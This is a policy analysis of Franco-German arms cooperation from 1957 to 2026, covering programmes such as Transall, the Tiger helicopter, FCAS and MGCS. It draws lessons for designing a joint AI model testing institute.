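The studies appear to disagree about war partly because they define it differently. Debre and Dijkstra tested wars between an organisation's own members, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni looked at wider upheavals, including the world wars and decolonisation. Her follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, again finds that outside shocks are a leading reason organisations end. Debre and Dijkstra accept that three of the four large organisations that died in their data ended after shocks of this size, but argue that much smaller shocks can end smaller bodies.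 For an AI body, a comparable shock might be suddenly losing access to the leading models, though no dataset covers such a case.

### Alive on paper

An organisation can also exist for decades without doing much. Julia Gray called such bodies "zombies" in a 2018 study of international economic organisations. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) reports that only about half of the organisations in her study functioned properly, and the rest were zombies or dead. Economic organisations may be unusually prone to this, but the share is large enough that counting survivors gives too optimistic a picture.

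The Arab Maghreb Union shows why it is hard to say when an international organisation has died. It stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency, and resumed its activities in 2012. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, like the compilers of the older dataset she builds on, counts an organisation as dead only after ten years without a sign of activity. Under that rule, a joint institute that tested its last AI model in 2030 could still count as alive in 2039.

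## Franco-German weapons programmes from 1957 to 2022

The datasets on international organisations leave out two-state partnerships, so the best evidence on France and Germany as a pair is the record of what they have tried to build together. *Die deutsch-französische Rüstungskooperation* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2018), from the German parliament's research service, describes more than thirty projects, although some were just German purchases of French equipment.

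The programmes usually began for political reasons. The French think tank IRIS (2015) calls politics the traditional main driver of defence cooperation between the two countries. The early motives fit that description and did not depend on the two armies wanting the same weapon. After the Élysée Treaty of 1963, France wanted some control over a West Germany that had regained its economic strength. It also wanted to limit American arms in Western Europe and sell its own to the Germans. German firms went from building French designs under licence to designing as equals by the end of the 1960s.

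The table gives the main cases. The dates for the start are those of the first agreement or joint planning.

| Programme | Begun | Reached German forces | Division of work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tank | 1957 | Never | Each country built its own prototypes | Split in 1963 into Leopard and AMX-30 |
| Transall transport aircraft | 1958 | 1968 | Germany: fuselage and tail. France: wings and landing gear | 110 for Germany, 50 for France |
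| Milan anti-tank missile | 1963 | 1977 | Aérospatiale and MBB, through Euromissile | Orders from more than 40 states |
| HOT anti-tank missile | 1963 | 1978 | Same | Orders from 13 other states |
| Roland anti-aircraft missile | 1963 | 1981 | Same | Exports to nine other states, limited use in the US |
| Alpha Jet trainer | 1969 | 1979 | Dassault and Dornier, under a French state agency | 176 for France, 175 for Germany, and exports |
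| Second tank | 1977 | Never | Never settled | Abandoned in 1982 |
| Fighter | 1983 | Never | France wanted the lead | France left in 1985 |
| Tiger helicopter | 1984 | After 2002 | Assembly in both countries, later also Spain and Australia | In service in several versions |

Even the successful programmes were slow. Roland took 18 years to reach the German army, and the Tiger also took 18 years to go from its first agreement to series production.

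### Programmes that delivered

In the late 1950s both air forces needed a successor to the Noratlas, a French transport plane that German firms also built under licence. Both governments also wanted work for their aircraft factories once Noratlas production ended. France had overseas commitments and needed a long-range aircraft that could carry a large load and operate in deserts, whereas Germany wanted one that could make short and medium flights within central Europe and use very short runways.

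In 1958 France chose Nord Aviation and Germany chose Weser-Flugzeugbau, and the two governments split the development cost equally. Italy joined the early talks and then left. The Transall first flew in 1963, could land in about 400 metres, and stayed in service with both air forces for more than fifty years. The work was not especially harmonious, and the historian Florian Seiller gave his study of the period a title that translates as "You can't call that cooperation!" France was short of money and bought fewer than half as many aircraft as Germany. The only export order the Wissenschaftliche Dienste record was from South Africa, for nine aircraft.

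The Alpha Jet also served two purposes, because France wanted a trainer and Germany wanted a light attack aircraft. Dassault and Dornier built one airframe for both, with a 27 mm cannon for the Germans and a 30 mm one for the French. A French state agency managed the programme, so there was little doubt about who was in charge. Both governments offered foreign buyers cheap credit, which amounted to a subsidy. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste put orders from other countries at 500, which seems too high, because only about 480 aircraft were built and the two partners took 351 of them.

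The three missiles began with government agreements and studies in 1963. In 1972 the French firm Aérospatiale and the German firm MBB founded a joint company, Euromissile, to develop, make and sell them. Because Euromissile was based near Paris, only the French government decided on export licences. The two countries' 1972 export agreement made this arrangement easier to accept. Germany bought about 72,000 Milan missiles and France about 76,000.

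The two armies also disagreed over Roland. Germany refused to buy the first version, which worked only in clear weather, and waited for the all-weather one. Germany mounted it on its Marder vehicle, while France used its AMX-30 tank hull. Germany later dropped out of an upgrade after taking two trial vehicles, and France went on to buy 34. The United States joined the project in 1974 and stopped buying in 1981, after trouble with licensed production and rising costs. None of this ended the programme, because the partners needed to share only the missile and its basic equipment.

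### Two tanks and a fighter

France and Germany agreed in June 1957 to develop a common tank, and within weeks they had a joint specification for a 30-tonne vehicle with a powerful engine that could burn several fuels and a maximum width of 3.15 metres. Less than a year later Germany asked for 3.25 metres and France for 3.10. From 1959 each country built its own prototypes, and in June 1961 Germany began a trial series of 50 tanks. Each army already had its own tank by August 1963, when the two designs were compared in a test in Champagne under Italian supervision.

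The German tank was six tonnes heavier than the French one but about 10% faster. France had meanwhile changed its defence strategy and could not pay for tank production before 1965, so Germany went ahead alone and named its tank the Leopard that November. Money was the immediate cause of the break, but building separate prototypes had made it easy for either side to leave.

Planning for another joint tank began in 1977. Germany wanted to put a new flat turret on the chassis of its Leopard 2, and France refused. The French army needed to replace its tanks from 1991 and the German army only from 1996, and the French wanted a lighter vehicle. The two sides also quarrelled over rights to use the design in export orders. They gave up in 1982 after the Bundestag's defence committee opposed the project, a clear case of the domestic veto that Putnam described. In June 2026 the German broadcaster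 DW reported that disagreement over weight was complicating the MGCS tank as well.

Germany's joint tank projects failed with other partners as well as with France. *A Standard European Tank?* (Cubbin, 2019) examines two attempts with France, one with the United States (1963–70) and one with Britain (1971–77), none of which succeeded. The only truly collaborative tank Cubbin counts as a success is an Anglo-American model of 1917–18. He declines to rank the designs because armies have their own philosophies of tank warfare. Since Germany took part in all four attempts, the comparison gives more reason to doubt that France was to blame than that Germany was.

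In 1983 the air forces of France, Germany, Britain, Italy and Spain agreed on an outline of a common fighter. France wanted a plane light enough to fly from its aircraft carriers, and it wanted Dassault to have design authority, the right to take the final technical decisions. In August 1985 Britain, Germany and Italy decided to go on without France, and Spain joined them in September. That month a German newspaper ran the headline "Dassault feels strong enough on its own". The four countries built the Eurofighter, and Dassault built the Rafale.

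*Partners and rivals (1991)*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, compares this episode with the Alpha Jet. Its argument is that a stronger firm cares about its lead over its partner as well as about its profit. A very weak partner contributes too little to be worth having, and a partner of nearly equal strength may use what it learns to catch up. The stronger firm does best somewhere in between. The article writes its payoff as

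y = κx − αeˣ

where x is the weaker firm's capability divided by the stronger firm's, κ is the weight of the benefits from working together, and α is how much the stronger firm minds losing its lead. The payoff is highest at x = ln(κ/α). If κ is 5 and α is 3, the best partner is about half as capable (x ≈ 0.51). If the firm minds more and α rises to 4, the best partner is only about a fifth as capable (x ≈ 0.22). In both examples the payoff is negative even at its highest point, so the weaker firm has to offer something extra, such as better terms, before the stronger one will agree.

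The capability gap between the firms was moderate for the Alpha Jet and small for the fighter. Both fit the model, but two cases are weak evidence for a curve, and the capability scores use a simple scale of one to five. Euromissile fits less well, because the German side was an equal partner by 1972 and the company still flourished.

### The Tiger helicopter

In 1984 France and Germany drew up joint requirements for a combat helicopter, the Tiger. They stopped the project in 1986 because it cost too much and restarted it a year later. Germany had wanted the Tiger to destroy Soviet tanks. After reunification it no longer needed a helicopter for that, so it changed its version into a multi-purpose model, the UH Tiger. France chose a version for air combat and fire support (HAP) and later moved to one with a stronger attack role (HAD).

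The first Tiger flew in April 1991, and series production began in 2002. By then the two governments had cut back their original plan to buy 427 helicopters, 212 for Germany and 215 for France. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste give the final orders as 84 for Germany and 67 for France, with another 24 for Spain and 22 for Australia. Spreading a fixed development cost over 151 helicopters instead of 427 makes the development cost per helicopter about 2.8 times as high. Despite the smaller numbers, the Tiger had final assembly lines in Germany, France, Spain and Australia.

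Cooperation broke down even on the main anti-tank weapon. France, Germany and Britain agreed in 1988 to develop a family of missiles called Trigat, with Belgium and the Netherlands as associates. Britain and the Netherlands left in 2002 and France in 2004, which made Germany the only user. Germany ordered 680 missiles for €380 million, or about €560,000 each. Including development, each missile cost about €1.3 million, a price that Germany's federal auditors criticised.

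In 2017 an average of about 12 of Germany's 62 Tiger helicopters were ready for use, according to the defence ministry. A shortage of spare parts was probably one of several causes. Small fleets in different versions also make spares and training more expensive. Australia has since retired its Tigers.

The Tiger Mark III upgrade gave the partners a chance to bring the versions closer together. In 2017 the Franco-German Ministerial Council agreed to cooperate on the upgrade, which was to replace obsolete parts and improve the weapons of the German, French and Spanish fleets from 2020. By July 2021 *Why does European cooperation fail so often?* (2021), from the French defence site Meta-Defense, listed it among the programmes that had stopped because of operational and industrial differences between France and Germany. In March 2022 France and Spain signed the contract without Germany, covering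 42 French and 18 Spanish helicopters. Germany now plans to retire its Tigers.

Public accounts of the quarrel are thin, so it is hard to say how much of Germany's refusal was due to the helicopter's poor record, its price or disagreement over the work. Maulny and Mölling (2020) interviewed officials and company representatives in both countries for *Consent, Dissent, Misunderstandings* while the Mark III was under discussion. They described differences over the political framework for joint projects and misperceptions of each other's position, which suggests that the helicopter was not the only problem.

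On the five checks for durability, the Tiger survived changes of government and the 1986 halt, but its two founders did not both remain willing to pay for improvements.

### Merged companies and a joint agency

After seeing the harm that workshare disputes caused, firms and governments tried two remedies. The firms' remedy was to merge, since a single company has less reason to argue internally over who makes each part. In 1992 Aérospatiale and the German company DASA combined their helicopter businesses in Eurocopter, now Airbus Helicopters. In 2001 the French, British and Italian missile makers formed MBDA, which also took in Euromissile's business.

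A merged company still has to please its customers. Eurocopter kept separate assembly lines for the Tiger, and the NH90 transport helicopter, which it built with Italian and Dutch partners, was assembled on six, in Germany, France, Italy, Finland, Spain and Australia. The dispute over the Tiger Mark III came long after one company had taken over the work in both France and Germany. Mergers seem to have removed much of the rivalry between firms without reducing the disagreement between governments.

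The governments' remedy was a procurement agency, the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation (OCCAR). Britain, France, Germany and Italy signed the OCCAR treaty in September 1998, and it took effect in January 2001. The UK government's *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* (2007) gives the full text, in which members agree to stop calculating juste retour programme by programme and to seek the longer-term balance that HCSP recommends. They also agree to generally award contracts to the most competitive bidder.

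They did not fully trust this, so they added a safeguard for the first three years. The supervisory board had to act if a country's firms received orders worth less than 66% of what the country paid into a programme, or if the overall imbalance passed 4%. A state that paid €300 million into one programme could therefore expect the board to act if its firms won less than €198 million in orders.

Most decisions require unanimity. A few, such as choosing the director or admitting a new member, need a "reinforced qualified majority", which ten opposing votes can block. Each founding state has ten votes, so any of them can veto these decisions alone.

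It is hard to establish whether OCCAR has worked. According to its *Policies & Methods*, the agency still records how each country's work compares with its payments, and the board may step in when the two diverge. Juste retour has therefore loosened but not disappeared. The agency delivered COBRA, a radar that locates enemy artillery, to France, Germany and Britain from 2004, though the project dated from the 1980s. It also ran the contract for the A400M transport plane. In 2010 the buyers had to find another €1.5 billion to rescue the programme, and by 2018 the final version was eleven years late. Bellais's example of paying a firm to learn what another already knew comes from the same aircraft, so the new principle did not stop workshare from affecting who worked on the engine.

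This evidence is not a fair test of the rule, because governments had already divided the work on several programmes, including the Tiger, before OCCAR took them over. There is also no matching set of programmes run without OCCAR for comparison. The Tiger Mark III is better evidence of OCCAR's limits. The convention requires each member to give preference to equipment it has helped develop through OCCAR, but Germany could still decline the upgrade.

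The staffing rules look like a clearer success, at least on paper. OCCAR's employees may not take instructions from any government, and the convention forbids duplicating posts in a programme division to satisfy two countries. Pay follows the scales of bodies such as NATO rather than any member's civil service scales. A joint AI institute that had to reconcile French and German pay could do the same.

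### What separated success from failure

*Towards a European Weapons Procurement Process*, a paper from the research institute of the Western European Union, lists doctrine, replacement schedules, budget cycles and industrial "entitlements" among the problems of buying weapons together. Most explanations of the Franco-German record draw on the same few ideas, and each is hard to reconcile with at least one case.

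Franco-German programmes seem to have depended less on a shared requirement than on whether the partners could confine their differences to parts that each could choose separately. The Transall succeeded with two sets of requirements, while the 1957 tank failed with a joint specification. Each country could choose its own cannon for the Alpha Jet and its own vehicle for Roland. But a tank's weight and width affect nearly everything else in its design, and so does a requirement that a fighter land on a carrier. The Tiger fell in between, since each country could have its own version, but this led to small fleets and expensive support. Two governments can run different AI tests side by side, but they would have to agree on a single public verdict on whether a model is safe, much as they would on a tank's weight.

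Joint programmes benefited from an arrangement that both sides accepted for the life of the project, whether or not it named a lead firm. The economics of joint programmes suggests that a clear leader should help, and the Alpha Jet supports the idea. But the Transall partners split the development costs equally and Euromissile was a company of equals, and both delivered. Having a leader did not guarantee success either. The joint fighter and tank of 2017 both had agreed leaders, but Taylor (2026), in *What's left of Franco-German defence cooperation?*, argues that firms which joined later upset the balance. In 1985 the French demand to lead was one cause of the split.

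**Timing.** The five-year gap between the French and German replacement dates damaged the second tank project. In 1957, however, both armies wanted a new tank at about the same time, and the project still failed when one government ran short of money. The two countries' interest can also differ for other reasons. France pushed for ANS, a supersonic anti-ship missile begun in the early 1980s, while the German navy hesitated. Germany later made it a priority, but the programme still ended in 1990.

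**Export prospects.** The Milan and HOT missiles sold widely abroad, and the income gave both firms a reason to stay. The Transall transport aircraft had few export sales, but the partners kept building it. Good export prospects can also discourage cooperation, because a country that expects to sell its own product has less reason to share the sales. The makers of the Leopard and AMX-30 tanks built more than 6,500 and about 3,500 vehicles respectively, and France and Germany both found customers for their rival fighters.

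Another explanation fits more of the cases than any of these: whether a state could get an acceptable weapon without its partner. Germany was testing its own tank in 1961 and had another in production by 1982, and France had Dassault to build its combat aircraft. France left the Boxer armoured vehicle programme in 1999 to develop its own vehicle, and left the MEADS air-defence project for the SAMP/T. In terms of the hold-up problem, neither government had much to lose by leaving.

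This explanation has exceptions too. France had designed the Noratlas transport plane and the Fouga Magister trainer alone, but it shared the next generation of both because sharing was cheaper and kept factories busy. The explanation is also suspect because it is easy to apply in hindsight, since a state that leaves always ends up using something else. Still, it raises a concern for a joint AI institute. France and Germany now each have a national one, so either could leave a joint body and still have somewhere to test models.

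One arrangement from the same period avoided the problem by having each partner contribute something different. In July 2002, at Schwerin, the two armed forces agreed to give each other access to their reconnaissance satellites. Germany's SAR-Lupe satellites use radar, which works through cloud, and the French Helios satellites take optical images. Each country paid for its own system and needed only a link to the other's. In 2012 the defence ministries declared that they would continue the exchange with the next generation of satellites, and Germany later agreed to help pay for the new French ones in return for more of their images. The partners had no joint design to argue over, and a state that left would have lost images that its own satellites could not take.

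## The joint fighter, tank and patrol aircraft, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017, at a joint cabinet meeting in Paris, Macron and Merkel's governments agreed to develop a fighter together and to work towards a common tank and a common maritime patrol aircraft. These projects were harder than the satellite exchange, which had left each country in charge of its own equipment, because each needed a single design. Nine years later, none of the three exists even as a prototype. The two states are still working together on data links, research and a tank company that they plan to own equally.

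### From a handshake to a contract

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to combine a crewed fighter, accompanying drones and a "combat cloud", a secure network through which aircraft, drones and other forces share data. It was meant to replace France's Rafale and the Eurofighters of Germany and Spain, according to Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), an AFP report. The French aircraft maker Dassault and the European aerospace group Airbus shook hands on the fighter at the Berlin air show in 2018, eight years before the split, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*. That June the two governments agreed that France would lead the fighter project and Germany the tank project, so each country accepted the junior role in one project.

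Spain signed a letter of intent in February 2019 and joined formally that June. Its entry brought money and a third customer, but it also changed the division of work on the fighter, which France and Germany had planned to split equally. With three equal national shares, Dassault still led the project but had only the French third, while Airbus, which builds military aircraft in both Germany and Spain, had the other two.

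The partners divided the programme into seven parts, which they called pillars:

| Part | Lead | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Dassault | France |
| Engine | EUMET, a joint company of Safran and MTU | France and Germany |
| Drones | Airbus | Germany |
| Combat cloud | Airbus | Germany |
| Sensors | Indra | Spain |
| Stealth | Airbus's Spanish arm | Spain |
| Simulation and overall coherence | Dassault, Airbus and Indra | All three |

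This arrangement applies juste retour to leadership by giving every country something to lead. It worked tolerably well in some cases, such as the engine. Safran and MTU, the engine makers, had also argued over who should lead, but in 2019 they agreed that Safran would lead design and MTU would lead maintenance after delivery. The fighter was harder to divide because Dassault and Airbus both wanted authority over the same decisions at the same time.

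The governments paid in stages. A concept study in early 2019 cost €65 million, and a first round of technology work, Phase 1A, cost €150 million a year later.

### Eighteen months without a contract

Phase 1B, which was meant to prepare a flying demonstrator, was worth about twenty times as much as Phase 1A, so the firms could no longer postpone the difficult questions. The three governments agreed on terms in May 2021, and the Bundestag's budget committee approved the German share in June, but the companies had no contract until December 2022.

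Design authority was the main obstacle. Dassault argued that a fighter needs a single architect who is responsible for its safety and can overrule the partners. Airbus had helped to build the Eurofighter and did not want to become a subcontractor on an aircraft for which Germany and Spain were paying two-thirds of the cost. Both positions were reasonable. The companies clashed most sharply over the flight controls, the software and hardware that keep a modern fighter stable, because whoever designs them has a strong influence on the rest of the aircraft.

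Intellectual property was the other obstacle. Contracts of this kind distinguish between background knowledge, which a firm brings to the programme, and foreground knowledge, which it creates in the programme with public money. Dassault was willing to share foreground knowledge but wanted to protect its background knowledge, including what it had learned from decades of building fighters alone. German politicians worried that, without enough access, Germany would have to ask Dassault before repairing or modifying the aircraft. The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in practice, because an engineer cannot do much with new flight-control code without understanding the old code it builds on.

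The €3.2 billion contract that ended the delay covered about three and a half years of work, with the three states paying equal shares. It confirmed Dassault as prime contractor for the fighter and Airbus as its main partner. But it applied only to this stage, so the firms would have to negotiate again before building and flying a demonstrator. The money was due to run out around the middle of 2026.

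### The second deadlock

Those talks went badly. Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, complained to French deputies in 2025 that he had to lead the fighter project with only a third of the work. In July that year, German media reported that Dassault wanted about 80% of it. Trappier denied this and said the issue was the authority to lead. Merz and Macron hoped to settle the dispute by the end of 2025 but did not. By early March 2026, Dassault was publicly blaming Airbus.

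The governments then asked two mediators, one French and one German, for proposals to rescue the project, but the mediators found none that both sides would accept. Throughout these weeks Dassault's chief executive kept insisting that his company could build the aircraft alone and opposed any arrangement in which it would be "co-managed", Space War reported.

Merz and Macron sounded more hopeful than the mediators' results justified. Merz had promised earlier in the year to fight "until the very last moment" for joint European projects, above all those with France. Macron denied in April that the fighter project was dead. The two leaders gave up the fighter project in early June on the sidelines of a summit in Montenegro, as Rinke reported on 8 June.

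### Firms, requirements and blame

Both governments blamed the companies. A German official told AFP that the leaders had accepted that the firms would not "come together on building a joint combat aircraft", and an official at the Élysée, the French president's office, cited the "inability of the industrial partners" to agree. Dassault blamed Airbus and the principle of shared control. Cédric Perrin, who chairs the French Senate's defence committee, criticised Macron as the only person who still believed in the project. None of these sources is neutral.

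France and Germany also disagreed about what the aircraft had to do, which no company could have settled. France wanted an aircraft that could land on its carrier and deliver its nuclear weapons. Carrier landings require stronger landing gear, a reinforced frame and a hook to catch the ship's cables, and the aircraft must be light and slow enough to stop within the length of the deck. These requirements would add weight or reduce performance for every user, including air forces that never fly from ships. Germany has no carrier, and in 2022 it had ordered American F-35s to carry the American nuclear bombs stationed on its territory, so it needed neither capability. Merz said so publicly, and according to Rinke, Merz had also openly questioned whether a new crewed fighter made sense for the German air force at all.

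The timing favours the industrial explanation. France's requirements were already known in 2017, since the Rafale flies from the carrier and carries nuclear missiles and France wanted a replacement for it. The partners signed three rounds of contracts despite their different requirements. The firms first reached deadlock in 2021 and 2022, when Merkel's government and then Scholz's supported the aircraft, so a dispute over control could stop the work even without Merz's doubts.

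However, the governments were the customers, and a customer that badly wants a product can impose terms on its suppliers. France had little room to do so because no other French company designs fighters. Germany had more room, but by 2026 its chancellor doubted that it needed the aircraft. Most plausibly, the firms caused the deadlock, and the difference in requirements left the governments without enough reason to force a solution. Both factors were also present in the 1985 split over the Eurofighter.

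A joint AI testing institute could easily put its director in Dassault's position of leading a project without controlling most of the work. Suppose the director were French but most of the testers remained employees of national bodies that set their tasks and decided their promotions. The director would be responsible for the results but have little power over how the testers produced them.

### The tank

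Germany led the Main Ground Combat System (MGCS), which was meant to replace its Leopard 2 and France's Leclerc. The tank was originally due to enter service between 2040 and 2045 (Loeve 2026, *Franco-German KNDS launches new tank for France as joint project lags*). The natural contractor was KNDS, formed by the merger of KMW and Nexter. Members of the Bundestag also wanted a role for Rheinmetall, which makes the Leopard 2's gun, and Rheinmetall joined in 2019.

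The two countries kept to an equal split, so Rheinmetall's share came out of the German half. KMW had to divide its work with a competitor, while Nexter kept the whole French half. Taylor had this case in mind, among others, in arguing that late arrivals upset the balance. The firms also disagreed about the main gun, which determines the size of a tank's ammunition and much of its turret. Rheinmetall offered a 130 mm gun and the French side a 140 mm one. In 2022 Rheinmetall unveiled a complete tank of its own, the Panther.

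In September 2023 the French and German defence ministers again assured the public that they were committed to the joint tank (Ruitenberg, 2023, *France, Germany remain committed to new tank, defense ministers say*). The German minister, Boris Pistorius, also had to explain an effort by some Leopard 2 users to upgrade that tank, which he called an industry initiative. In April 2024 he and his French counterpart, Sébastien Lecornu, signed an agreement that divided the project into eight technical areas and split the work equally between the two countries. A year later KNDS's German and French arms, Rheinmetall and the French electronics firm Thales set up a joint project company in Cologne, with equal shares. This gave the governments a single company to contract with, eight years after the project's launch.

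The July 2026 conclusions of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council set out a research programme on "collaborative combat", in which vehicles share data and act together, rather than a tank to build. France and Germany will study mission systems, autonomous driving and sensors that could go on crewed or uncrewed tracked vehicles. The German defence ministry called this technology "platform-independent", according to CPM Defence Network's *Bundesregierung will 50 Prozent der Anteile an KNDS übernehmen* (2026), a trade news report that describes the programme as moving away from a pure tank.

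On 8 October General Fabien Mandon, the head of the French armed forces, told the National Assembly's defence committee that "we have to acknowledge that the Germans have withdrawn from the project". *After the Fighter, the Tank* (Tran, 2026) reports that his office posted a clarification online shortly before midnight. The next day, according to the same paper, Pistorius and the French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told reporters while visiting a defence site near Bordeaux that the tank project was going ahead. The German news agency dpa reported in *Paris und Berlin wollen Panzerprojekt MGCS weiter vorantreiben* (2026) that both countries wanted to keep it, possibly in a slimmer form.

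General Mandon and the ministers contradicted each other less than it seemed. The ministers could truthfully say that MGCS continued, because it still existed as a name and a research programme. Mandon was talking about the vehicle, which the July text had already replaced with a proof of concept. He said that the two armies' officers had not wasted the several years they spent working out what a future tank should look like, but that the industrial news was not good.

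France expects to withdraw the Leclerc around 2037, but its armed forces now expect the new tank only in the late 2040s, according to Großwald's *Germany Has Left the MGCS Tank, France's Chief of Defence Staff Says* (2026). An intermediate tank is to fill the gap. KNDS showed a candidate, the CAPINT, at a trade fair near Paris a week after the fighter decision. It has a chassis from the company's German division and a gun from the French one. KNDS presented it as a step towards MGCS, but it may turn out to be a substitute, because an army that receives a new tank in the late 2030s will not urgently need another one ten years later.

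### The patrol aircraft

The Maritime Airborne Warfare System (MAWS), the least known of the three projects, had already shown how an interim purchase can end a joint plan. It was meant to replace the French and German navies' ageing submarine-hunting aircraft, France's Atlantique 2 and Germany's P-3C Orion, from about 2035. The two governments signed a letter of intent in 2018 and paid for early studies.

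Germany's Orion patrol aircraft could not last until the joint replacement was ready. In June 2021, the month the Bundestag's budget committee approved the next phase of the joint fighter, Germany ordered five American P-8A Poseidons for about €1.1 billion. It called them a stopgap and later raised the order to eight. France had offered to lend Germany some of its own aircraft in the meantime. It concluded that Germany, with a new fleet, would not buy another in 2035, and in 2022 it commissioned studies for a national patrol aircraft.

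Germany needed patrol aircraft ten years before the joint one could arrive, and a finished one was on sale. Company rivalry and disputes over design authority had little to do with the outcome. The second Franco-German tank project had a similar problem with replacement dates around 1980. Such a mismatch could affect AI testing much faster, because new models appear every few weeks. If a joint institute took three years to open, the two national bodies would have to hire testers, write tests and build relations with developers in the meantime, and few ministers would then want to dismantle what they had built.

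### What the governments kept

The German official who spoke to AFP in June called the combat cloud the real core of FCAS, a "nervous system" linking aircraft, drones and other equipment, and said it would continue as a European system. Germany had not always described the cloud that way, as the fighter had been the centrepiece for nine years. Loeve and Rinke (2026) report in *Franco-German defense cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet* that both countries had pledged to concentrate on data links and related software.

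The Franco-German Defence and Security Council turned the pledge into a task on 17 July. France and Germany are to define a "European collaborative combat standard" so that fighters, drones and other air systems from different European countries can work together. They also plan a secure framework with an open, modular architecture and shared interfaces, so that any manufacturer that follows the rules can connect its aircraft. The text gives no budget or date for the standard, so it is a statement of intent. But the standard would cover all European air systems and would work equally well with one new fighter or with three competing ones.

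The same document records a less noticed success, the Franco-German air transport squadron at Évreux, in Normandy, which is due to reach full joint operational capability by the end of 2026. The two countries bought the same American transport plane, the C-130J, and share the base, the training and the maintenance. They never had to agree on a design or divide factory work, since an American firm had already settled both. The squadron depends on a supplier outside the partnership, which is a disadvantage when, as Loeve and Rinke reported, the two governments disagree about how far Europe should rely on American weapons. It is still a better parallel than a fighter programme for a joint team that tests other people's AI models.

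Other joint work has continued despite unresolved disagreements. France and Germany agreed to reaffirm their support for IRIS², the European Union's planned satellite communications network, while Berlin was planning its own military constellation. In the July text, they promise to explore how the two networks could work together. For a "digital backbone" for military data, they will examine the French ARCADIA system alongside German alternatives. In both cases, they are trying to connect two national systems after each country has made its choice.

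### The company with two equal owners

KNDS has outlasted all the joint designs. The 2015 merger split its ownership equally between Wegmann Holding, which belonged to the German families behind KMW, and GIAT Industries, a holding company of the French state. KNDS has more than 11,000 employees and had sales of €4.4 billion in 2025, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gespräche zu KNDS-Einstieg*. Its order book at the end of that year was €33.1 billion, about seven and a half years of sales at that rate.

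Its success is weak evidence about joint products, though, because for most of its history it sold hardly any. The German half built Leopards and howitzers, and the French half built its own vehicles and guns. In 2018 the company demonstrated a possible combination by mounting a Leclerc turret on a Leopard chassis. It followed with an improved version in 2022 and one with a 140 mm gun in 2024, but neither army ordered any of them. Until CAPINT, the merger mainly put two national product lines in one company, so the two halves had little to fight over.

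When the German families decided to sell their shares in the arms maker KNDS, Berlin wanted a stake to protect technology and jobs. On 22 June 2026, two weeks after giving up the fighter, France and Germany announced an agreement to hold equal shares, as Hürriyet Daily News' *France, Germany reach deal on arms maker KNDS, paving way for IPO* reported. Germany aimed for 40% and intended to reduce its holding later, and its economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said the two countries would now decide on the company's development as equals, according to onvista's *Bundesregierung will mit 40 Prozent bei KNDS einsteigen* (2026). The Bundestag's budget committee approved the plan on 26 June, as ntv's *Bund steigt mit 40 Prozent bei Rüstungskonzern KNDS ein* (2026) reported. France would sell a tenth of the company and the German families their last tenth, leaving 20% for stock market investors.

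In July KNDS postponed the flotation because defence shares were volatile, and investor interest had been limited. The conclusions of 17 July still called for a "timely" listing. By November Germany was seeking the full 50%. CPM Defence Network cited a *Handelsblatt* report of 5 November that the government had signed an agreement, but the next day the economy ministry said it was still negotiating with the family. A few days later *Der Spiegel* reported a price of €6.6 billion, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Bericht* (2026). If that price is for half of the company, it values the whole at €13.2 billion, below the €15 billion to €18 billion that Bloomberg reported in June.

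The change in KNDS's ownership matters more than the purchase price. For eleven years, one state and one family have owned the company, and the family presumably cared mostly about the value of its shares. Under the new plan, two states will each hold half, with no outside shareholders to cast a deciding vote. This creates the two-veto problem, in which either state can block a decision. CPM Defence Network expects theoretical gains from better coordination but warns that the purchase could make defence technology cooperation with France harder. The company's good record under the old owners is therefore only weak evidence about how it will do under the new ownership.

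A 50/50 company can cope as long as its two halves can operate separately. KNDS will face hard decisions when it has to close a plant, choose one gun for both armies or appoint a chief executive. If it can make them with two governments as owners, it will be the best recent evidence that France and Germany can run something together for a long time.

### Why the projects lasted so long

The fighter project had its first serious deadlock in 2021 but did not end until 2026, and the tank project, which had no agreed gun in 2022, is still officially alive. Both lasted partly because staying was cheap. The three main FCAS contracts added up to about €3.4 billion, or 3.4% of the €100 billion that the whole project might have cost. Each state's third of Phase 1B came to roughly €300 million a year. That money let leaders avoid announcing a failure and paid for technology that the firms could use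 elsewhere.

Low spending also made the project easy to drop when the contract ran out. Money already spent can hold partners together, but here 97% of the bill was still to come. The first and final deadlocks both arose when the partners had to agree on the next, more expensive stage. In between, the project could look healthy because nobody had to make a difficult decision. A joint AI institute with a fixed five-year budget would probably show the same pattern, with a quiet middle period and the real test at renewal.

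The link between the projects also kept them going. France led the fighter because Germany led the tank, so giving up one put the other at risk. The governments cut the tank back to research less than six weeks after they dropped the fighter. The timing is consistent with a package deal but does not prove there was one, since the tank had many problems of its own.

Delay also hurt nobody immediately, because France could keep improving the Rafale, and Germany had its Eurofighters and was buying F-35s. According to Tran, France has set aside €628 million for 2027 to develop the F5, the next version of the Rafale. That is about twice what it was paying each year for its share of Phase 1B. Part of the F5 work is to produce technology for a national successor. These national fallbacks removed the urgency that might have forced a compromise, and they made it safe to pretend for a while that one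 was coming.

Perrin thought persisting was a mistake, and told AFP that the sooner the decision came, the less time France would waste in moving on. Losing four or five years is a serious delay for an air force that needs an aircraft in the 2040s. But the firms signed a contract in 2022, and engineers in three countries worked under it for more than three years, so it was not clear in 2021 that the bargain was dead. At the time, spending a few hundred million euros a year to find out whether a €100 billion project could work was not obviously foolish. The worse mistake was to sign Phase 1B without settling who would control the next phase, because that guaranteed a second quarrel over the same question.

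### Why data links and research survived

France and Germany can share a data link without wanting the same aircraft. France can build a fighter that lands on ships, Germany can buy something else, and both can follow the same rules for exchanging data. Similarly, each country had fitted its own cannon to the Alpha Jet and mounted Roland on its own vehicle. A standard also needs no assembly line, so ministers have fewer jobs to divide.

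Another reason is that both countries had national alternatives to the joint fighter and the joint tank, as in several earlier projects, but a common standard has no national alternative. A data link that only French aircraft can use does not help French and German pilots fight together, which is the purpose of a common link. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it.

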